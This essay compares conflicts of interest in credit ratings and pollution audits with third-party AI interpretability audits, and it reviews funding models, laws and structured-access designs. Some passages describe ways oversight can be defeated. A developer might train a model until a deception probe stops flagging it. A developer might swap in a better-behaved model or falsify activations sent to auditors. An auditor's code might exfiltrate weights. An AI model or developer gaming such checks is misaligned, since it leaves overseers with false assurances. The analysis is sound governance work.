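A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts divided into slices called tranches. When borrowers fail to pay, the lowest tranche loses money first and the AAA tranche last. Issuers want a large AAA tranche because investors accept lower interest on it. A rating agency uses a statistical model to calculate how large that tranche can safely be, but its staff may then adjust the result.

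*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) measured these departures at one leading agency, using 916 CDOs. The following figures come from a 2009 draft of the paper. The agency adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1% of the CDO's value to the AAA tranche. In the fifth of CDOs for which the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, the average share was 42.6% under the model, but the agency allowed 69.4%. Where the model allowed the largest AAA tranches, the average adjustment was close to zero.

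Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the experience of a CDO's managers or by extra protection such as insurance, which could have given analysts good reason to overrule the model. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, when milder ones would be expected if the analysts had known something reassuring that the model left out. Of the AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007, 91.2% met only the agency's standard for AA. After allowing for both the adjustments and this lower standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

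To find out why the agency made the adjustments, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang examined competition between agencies, using 716 CDOs for which they had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its own figure by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted its figure by about 3.5%. They call this catering, meaning that an agency relaxes its standards to keep the business. In pure shopping, each agency keeps to its standards and the issuer picks the result it likes.

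CDO tranches rated AAA by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one. If issuers had only been shopping for ratings, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the crisis about refusing one questionable deal, after which the banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

Issuer payment may not fully explain inaccurate ratings. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping has led agencies to inflate ratings, but argues that critics are wrong to expect accurate ratings once that incentive is gone. A study of 30 years of Moody's data, described in Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011), found that 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages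 and other loans. Agencies' strong commercial interest in the loan-backed securities could explain the difference, but so could their much more limited experience of how those securities behave in a housing crash.

### When reputation is enough

The agencies' usual defence is that their business depends on investors' trust. A simple model shows when this should keep them honest. Let *g* be what an agency gains by inflating a rating, *p* the chance of exposure, and *V* the future profit it would then lose. It pays the agency to inflate when

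*g* > *pV*.

Suppose an agency would gain $1 million by inflating a rating and would lose a reputation worth $20 million if exposed. Inflating the rating is profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. At 4%, the expected loss is $0.8 million, and at 6% it is $1.2 million.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) helps to explain what determines these quantities. In a 2010 draft of the model, an agency privately assesses whether an investment is good or bad, with some chance of error, and then chooses what to report. Investors discover a lie only if the investment defaults. The chance of exposure, *p*, is therefore the chance that a negative assessment was correct multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If these are 80% and 5%, *p* is 4%. If a recession raises the chance of default to 7.5%, *p* rises to 6%. The same agency could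 therefore find it more profitable to inflate ratings in a boom but to report honestly in a recession.

Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agency's conflict of interest. A false AAA is worth buying only because the trusting investors will pay more for the bond, so the gain, *g*, rises with their number. Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that return often or sell large amounts.

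Their most surprising result is that, under a broad range of assumptions, the market works less efficiently with two rating agencies than with one. Two ratings can give investors more information than one, but a second agency also gives the issuer another chance to find a favourable rating and hide the less favourable one.

The model assumes that after a default, investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption somewhat extreme. An agency can often blame the data or the method, so its lies are less likely to be exposed in practice than the model implies.

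### Competition from Fitch

Becker and Milbourn tested how competition affected corporate bond ratings, which issuers can't easily shop for. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared the ratings Moody's and S&P gave as Fitch's share changed.

The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share, about 14 percentage points, went with an average rise of 0.19 of a step, equivalent to about one company in five moving up one step, such as from A− to A. Ratings also became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below BBB− were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated BBB− or above, compared with 2.2 times as likely when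 Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that a new competitor reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation. In the invented example, if competition halved *V* to $10 million, the expected loss from a 6% chance of exposure would fall to $0.6 million, and inflating the rating would be profitable again.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, however, so some hidden feature of an industry could have both attracted Fitch and raised the industry's ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its market shares in 1995. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the relationship with their own controls for this problem in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, so it may not be causal. The effect may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign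 credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

### Agencies that investors pay

If issuers' fees cause the bias, agencies that charge investors should do better. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to recognise the risk of default, even after the study adjusted for Moody's preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies more accurately by risk.

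An agency paid by investors may also improve its rivals' work. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings then responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. This seems to conflict with the evidence on Fitch, but Fitch competed for the same issuers' fees, while Egan-Jones could make S&P look careless without giving issuers another place to buy a rating.

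Coverage by Egan-Jones also seems to change what companies disclose. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones rated their company, while coverage by S&P had no such effect.

A broader comparison weakens the case that who pays for a rating determines its quality. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with all three large agencies, which charge issuers. They found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Agencies that charge issuers can therefore differ as much from each other as from Egan-Jones.

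Investors also have a stake in ratings, since those who already own a bond may not want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) concludes that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, but that the bias is smaller when a company has more sophisticated investors. It is also hard to make investors pay. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) uses a theoretical model to show how free-riding by other investors helps keep such agencies from dominating the market, even if their ratings are more accurate.

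### AI auditors with few clients

Interpretability auditors paid by developers would face the same incentives as rating agencies, but in a smaller market. They would have few possible clients and would work for the same ones repeatedly, because developers release new models often. Both conditions increase what an auditor gains by pleasing a client, since every report affects the chance of another contract.

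An auditor's errors are also less likely to be exposed than a rating agency's. Bond defaults are public, and researchers can count them for each rating. If an auditor wrongly reports that a model shows no sign of deception, no public event may reveal the error for years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Even if the error came to light, the auditor could defend its choice of probe, layer and threshold as reasonable at the time.

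The table applies the reputation model to an auditor, again with invented numbers. Money is in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Gain, *g* | Chance of exposure, *p* | Value of reputation, *V* | Expected loss, *pV* | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 6% | 20 | 1.2 | Honesty |
| The client brings twice as much business | 2 | 6% | 20 | 1.2 | Inflating |
| Errors seldom come to light | 1 | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | Inflating |
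| Exposure comes five years later | 1 | 6% | 12.4 | 0.75 | Inflating |

The last row discounts future losses by 10% a year, so a loss of $20 million in five years counts as 20 / 1.1⁵ = $12.4 million today.

The value of an auditor's reputation depends on who chooses auditors. If insurers or regulators reject reports from auditors they distrust, developers will want a trustworthy auditor and *V* will be high. If developers can choose freely and readers can't tell auditors apart, a reputation for strictness could lose an auditor business. This is one reason to consider taking the choice away from developers.

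Developers could also shop for a favorable report by asking several auditors for a preliminary view and publishing only one report. If they knew the auditor's method in advance, they might not need to hide unfavorable findings. CDO issuers could use the agencies' rating software to design a product before asking for a rating. Similarly, a developer that could run an auditor's probe could train its model until the probe stopped flagging it, without necessarily making the model more honest.

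### Non-profits and other limits of the comparison

The comparison works less well for a non-profit that takes no fee from developers. It has no contract to protect, but it may still need access to the next model. In the reputation model, *g* would be the value of keeping that access. The rating studies don't measure this dependence. Moody's can keep rating a company's bonds from public accounts after a quarrel, but an interpretability auditor who loses access to a closed model cannot examine its activations. Dependence on access could therefore put more pressure on an auditor than dependence on fees.

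A non-profit auditor could face less pressure to please developers, because its staff may care more about publishing an important finding than about being hired again. Donors who reward alarming findings could even bias it against developers, much as agencies paid by investors may lean towards what investors want to hear.

Auditors can also explain their conclusions in more detail than a letter grade allows. METR's reviews show where METR disagreed with Anthropic and why, even when both reached the same overall conclusion. Herpfer and Maturana point out that rating agencies rely on information that companies report and do not audit it. An AI auditor with enough access can run new tests, so a developer has less control over the evidence.

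The greatest practical difference between credit ratings and interpretability audits may be the number of cases. Jiang and colleagues could detect a shift of a fifth of a rating category because two agencies had rated the same bonds on comparable scales, both before and after one of them changed who paid. There are few interpretability audits of frontier models, and they don't use a common scale, so a bias of similar size among AI auditors could go undetected for years.

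## Who should choose and pay the auditor

The rating studies relied on changes that happened for other reasons, such as S&P's decision to start charging issuers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which economists changed the audit rules for randomly chosen companies. Its results are probably the best evidence on whether auditors become more honest when their clients no longer choose and pay them.

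### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can fine or close a plant that exceeds pollution limits.

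The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

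The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and moved 233 to new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
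- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors in the more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, so the researchers could measure how honest ordinary audits were. In 29% of cases, auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues.

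The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. They also reduced pollution, which about six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found more truthful reporting where the plant was not the firm's paying client, so the new rules did not work simply by bringing in more honest firms.

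### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year, but this evidence did not come from random assignment.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Repeat checks alone would have little effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep attracting business. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the readings.

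The reputation model for rating agencies helps explain why. Assigning auditors reduces what an auditor gains by pleasing the client, and repeat checks raise the chance of exposure. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had a 20% chance of a repeat check, the colleges would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of checking at least one.

Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for interpretability. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney within a few days should get similar results, but honest teams may explain the same model differently, as Mahale's study of GPT-2 small found. Repeat checks would therefore be much more useful for claims tested by a fixed procedure, such as the share of lies that a particular probe catches on new cases, than for open-ended accounts of why a model behaves as it does.

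Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working at the sample plants in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the experiment than it could use. Few organisations can study the internals of a frontier model, and their specialities differ. A random draw among three or four of them could assign a biological weapons specialist to examine a deception probe.

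### Licensed private verifiers

In the leading proposals for AI, the government would license private firms, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess developers. The government would set the safety outcomes, and IVOs would compete to certify that developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". The non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation.

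Supporters argue that the companies understand frontier models better than legislators and officials do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Fathom praises the proposed federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026) because it would let verifiers improve their methods and let the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice.

The main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the auditor. Licensing does not remove this conflict of interest. The auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat had certificates from the regulator, which could already disqualify them. But the regulator considered audit reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so auditors had little reason to fear disqualification. Competition could make the problem worse, as it seems to have done when Fitch gained market share from the older credit rating agencies.

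A licence would give verifiers a stronger incentive if someone regularly repeated part of each verifier's work. These checks would be especially important for interpretability, where errors are seldom found otherwise.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer could lose money if it underestimates a model's danger, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment even if the developer would prefer a flattering one. The insurer could also demand an audit before offering cover, or charge more to a developer that refused one.

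However, insurers need a way to judge the risk before they can price it. The commentary in Fortune says that they have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification will make an insurance market possible. If so, insurance could not replace verification at the start, though insurers might later pay for it.

An insurer's incentives also weaken for the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for research that distinguishes between the two. An insurer also could not easily tell whether models that passed a deception probe were safer. Car insurers can compare their predictions with thousands of claims a year, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI.

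### A fund that all developers pay into

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that supports assessments. If contributions were compulsory or fixed well in advance, no developer could punish an auditor by withholding payment.

An article in Tech Policy Press sets out a plan of this kind. Because competition law may restrict what rivals can do together, the article recommends a fund arranged like the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute at first ran independently. The fund would require assessors to have a record of testing models and strong internal security, and would keep an adaptable list of approved methods. The article adds that money alone is not enough and calls for professional rules and checks such as the four-eyes principle, under which a second person must review each decision.

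The main objection is that developers may share interests. Each might like its rivals to face strict audits, but all might prefer audits that are cheap and avoid trade secrets. The plan would seek views on eligibility from the industry, as well as from academics and non-profits. If the industry had too much influence, the list of approved methods could leave out analysis of activations, and every auditor's report, however honest, would then cover only a narrow set of questions.

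The results from Gujarat only partly support an industry fund. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test a fund paid for by the companies under audit. They also assigned the auditors. If developers paid into a shared fund but each still chose its own auditor, auditors would keep most of their incentive to be lenient.

### Public bodies for the most sensitive work

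*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, recommends that public bodies take part in the grey-box and white-box evaluations that matter most for safety. These evaluations require some access to model internals. Private firms would do most black-box tests and company governance reviews under public oversight. Its main reasons are the possible harm to outsiders, the high cost of checking developers' claims and the sensitivity of the information.

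The recommendation draws on nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were severe or uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues say their study describes how these systems work but does not measure how well. It therefore shows how governments have usually handled similar problems, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

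The main objection to having public bodies do the audits is capacity. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, and they describe public bodies as independent but inflexible. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensed verifiers, argues that funding the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to run the tests would not be enough because "the tests don't exist yet", and that a competitive industry would attract the talent and investment to create them.

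This is a good argument for letting private groups invent methods, but it doesn't show that they should also judge the results. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In their example of cybersecurity at nuclear plants, private auditors and the companies help develop the methods, but only public bodies judge the results. Similarly, a university group or a private firm could design a deception probe on open models, and government staff with security clearance could run it on a closed one.

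Stein and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which a public body appoints a private auditor. This is the closest of these arrangements to the one in Gujarat. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, and the government would not have to employ all the specialists, although public tendering can be slow.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include testing models and their safeguards and conducting alignment assessments. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch models develop during training. The announced tasks do not explicitly include interpretability, though Anthropic's own alignment assessments have included it.

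Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is far more than the few million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimated for even their most demanding audits, but it would also pay for developing skills and tools. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, while saying that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

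Anthropic therefore accepts much of the case against client payment, but went ahead because the alternative was to wait. This is reasonable as a temporary measure. But the company under evaluation chose the evaluator and pays for the work, and these features caused trouble in Gujarat. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

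Accenture and Anthropic have other business together. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damaging finding about Claude could embarrass Accenture in front of its clients. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A ban on shareholding would not address a commercial relationship like this one.

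Accenture has many sources of income and a reputation outside AI to protect, whereas a specialist auditor might depend on three or four developers. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving them.

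Anthropic also works with METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Either could repeat a sample of Accenture's tests, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' tests in Gujarat. The check would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic chose the sample, because Anthropic selected all three evaluators.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The table compares the accord with the main laws and bills.

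| Measure | What it provides for | Who chooses the outsider | Does it reach model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | The developer | Not as a legal right |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office may evaluate a model | The AI Office | It can, through technical access requested by the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | Where "appropriate" |
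| California SB 53 | Disclosure of how the developer uses outside assessors | The developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audits from January 2028 | The developer arranges the audit | A compliance audit can be done without them |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Not yet decided | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for verifiers and a register of auditors | Not a duty to hire one | Depends on the standards |
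| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Annual audits, and continuous assessment of the largest developers | The developer, from licensed firms for the continuous assessment | It covers records of internal research, and possibly new tests |

The EU has the clearest legal route to a model's internals. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model when it needs to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. The office, rather than the developer, chooses any independent experts who take part. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. But Article 92 does not require routine audits, so a model could go on sale without being evaluated under it.

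Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to help show that they meet the Act's requirements. Those that sign agree to outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator. Access can extend to activations, but only where "appropriate", and much will depend on how that word is interpreted.

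California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the main difference between the Illinois law and the earlier laws in California and New York is that Illinois requires an independent audit.

Transparency Coalition counts Illinois, Virginia and California as the three states that passed measures on frontier audits in 2026. Only Illinois requires developers to be audited, and its law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Virginia told a state commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

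Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 passed. Transparency Coalition lists it as enacted and says it asks a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for verifiers. AI Frontiers says it failed, and describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. A narrower version without that protection may have passed later. The companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits.

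According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut's 2026 AI law goes further with licensing by setting up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. This gives developers a reason to seek it, but they would typically still choose and pay the certifier.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

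Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with support from both parties. The bill would create a federal system with two levels of outside review, depending on a developer's size. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the bill's referral to committee as the latest action.

The bill would require a "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to have an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill's definitions don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a major customer such as Accenture could audit Anthropic.

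A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit its methods for approval, disclose its funding sources and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The independence requirement may be hard to apply to a firm whose fees come mainly from AI developers.

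One rule in the bill would give verifiers a strong reason to be accurate. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the accuracy pay in Gujarat, but the bill relies on failures coming to light, whereas the researchers in Gujarat checked for errors at random.

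The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says an IVO would have access to "unredacted materials, records, and assessments at any time". This should let it read a developer's unpublished interpretability results, including steering experiments left out of a system card, and so detect selective reporting. The summary does not specify whether this access includes the model's weights or activations. An IVO could propose interpretability methods in its licence application, but the right to read an experiment's records would not by itself allow it to run new experiments.

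The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in this area, including third-party audits. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of state laws that impose such duties. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, federal audits could replace those required by Illinois before the first Illinois audit took place.

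## Proposals for giving outsiders access to closed models

An auditor may have a legal right to examine a closed model but no practical way to do so without taking a copy. Structured access refers to arrangements that try to solve this problem. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) takes the term from the researcher Toby Shevlane, who described "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls should stop the user from doing harm with the system and from modifying or copying it to escape the limits. Ordinary paid access to a chatbot is a simple version. Later proposals would keep the controls but let trusted outsiders see and change more.

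### What researchers need

Bucknall and Trager tried to establish the least access that would still let outsiders do useful safety research. They divided access into five kinds:

- Sampling means sending prompts and reading the replies, sometimes with the probability of each possible next word.
- Fine-tuning means training the model further.
- Inspecting means reading weights, activations or gradients.
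- Modifying means changing weights or activations, as in steering.
- "Meta" access covers training data, training snapshots, related models of different sizes, and facts about how the developer built the model.

Bucknall and Trager checked which kinds of access 66 safety papers had used and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine studied open models and two used a mixture. None relied only on a developer's public interface. The sample favours companies, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited those. But the interviews also suggested that interpretability research needs more than public access. One researcher said that for interpretability, at the current level of understanding, "you'd need everything".

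The interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever give outsiders this access safely. One thought outsiders could map which parts of a model matter for an answer without seeing the actual numbers. Another replied that any such tool would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research interface that offers word probabilities, fine-tuning, related models and more background information, and that they commit to keeping old versions available. That commitment matters for interpretability because nobody can recheck a finding about a withdrawn model version. Bucknall and Trager did not include activations among the core features, but they expected access to them to become important if interpretability methods matured. Anthropic now uses such methods in its pre-release tests.

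### Levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues call their graded levels AL1 to AL3. These are separate from the assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month, January 2026.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Working days | When it might suit | Matching standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, raw chain of thought, training snapshots, versions without safeguards | The system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
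| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's tests | At least 20 | A significant jump in ability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 | A release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

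The last column is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, because the Code names three standards that could count as "appropriate" access but doesn't list what each includes. They based it largely on what developers had already given outsiders. Black-box access before release was common, so they treated it as best practice. Developers had offered fine-tuning and word probabilities at various times, so they classed both as state of the art. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so they placed it beyond the state of the art.

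This is a sensible way to describe current practice, but it makes a weak rule. If the state of the art means whatever developers already allow, they can keep the standard low by refusing to allow more. Charnock and colleagues also relied on public information, so they could have missed confidential tests. The embedded evaluators developers have since appointed may have deeper access. For a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Chains of thought are text, so they belong to AL1 in this scheme.

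Even AL1 calls for more time than outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, which was about a week.

For interpretability, the most important question is which level includes activations. Charnock and colleagues describe limited access to activations as grey-box but leave it out of their list for AL2. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but puts selected activations in AL2. An auditor promised "AL2 access" could therefore train a probe under the second version but not the first. A contract would need to name the layers and the number of requests it covers.

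### An interface that returns activations

The simplest design extends a commercial interface. The auditor sends text and names a layer, and the developer's server returns that layer's activations along with the reply. This is enough to train probes and, with many activations, a sparse autoencoder, but steering also requires an interface that lets the auditor change the activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists several methods that need only one layer at a time, including probes that estimate how often a model makes things up.

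Activations reveal more than the auditor needs to know. The length of each list shows how wide the network is, and in the worst case the lists expose the weights. Suppose one component of the network multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, giving

*y* = *Wx*.

Anyone who sees enough different pairs of *x* and *y* can solve these equations for *W*. If each list has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 suitable pairs are enough. Real networks include steps that complicate the calculation, but Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker recover parts of a model. Researchers have inferred details of a model's size and design from word probabilities alone.

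A developer can make this much harder by limiting the number of requests and returning only one layer, so that nobody sees both the input and the output of a component. But these restrictions also make cheating easier. The developer's server produces every number the auditor receives, so the developer could run a better-behaved model or alter the activations. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggested that deeper access helps expose such substitutions, and an auditor who sees only one layer loses some of that protection.

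### Code that runs on the developer's machines

Instead of sending activations to the auditor, the developer can run the auditor's analysis next to the model. A working version exists for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service at Northeastern University in the United States, hosts large models and lets researchers experiment on them remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the process:

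1. The researcher writes code on their own computer, using software called NNsight, to say which parts of the model to read or change.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code immediately. It converts the code into a list of operations, with the point in the model where each one belongs, and sends the list to NDIF.
3. NDIF carries out the operations at those points while the model runs.
4. The researcher receives only the values that the code marked for saving.

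In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to a high value while the model completes the phrase "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the completion, for instance from "truth" to "lie". Researchers can also calculate gradients, steer the model or train it further, so this design permits all the main interpretability methods.

NDIF's main purpose is to save researchers money and engineering work. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised processors, which few universities can provide. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of the interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test. NDIF hosts the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and can load other models and training snapshots on request, according to its *Unlock the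 mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

NDIF is good evidence that remote interpretability is practical on very large models, but weaker evidence that a developer could offer it safely, because a service for open models doesn't need to keep the weights secret. On a closed model, an auditor's code might copy the weights and send them out. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth, which makes large thefts slower and easier to notice. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the developer let only one gigabyte leave per day, copying the whole model would take about five and a half years. An auditor could still export hundreds of millions of probe scores a day.

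The developer could also read the auditor's code before running it, but would then learn what the auditor was looking for. Bucknall and Trager describe a partial solution from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. The auditor would write and correct the code on a mock version of the system, then send only the finished code to run on the real one. The developer would see less of the auditor's trial and error, but it would still control the machines and could run the code on a different model.

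### A secure room on the developer's premises

An auditor who works on site can use any method the developer's staff can, and can also read documents and question the people who trained the model. The developer can supply the computer, block it from copying files to other devices, record each session and close the account when the work ends. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries that already use escorts, staff screening and supervised document rooms.

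These controls can't stop auditors from remembering what they saw. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally pass on one company's methods to another. The auditor can watch the test, but the developer still prepares the machine and chooses which copy of the model to load.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work for security but considered it unfeasible as a general system in 2025. No international body had the authority to inspect AI developers, and governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These objections mainly apply to compulsory inspections across borders. A developer can still invite an evaluator in, as Anthropic has done with Accenture.

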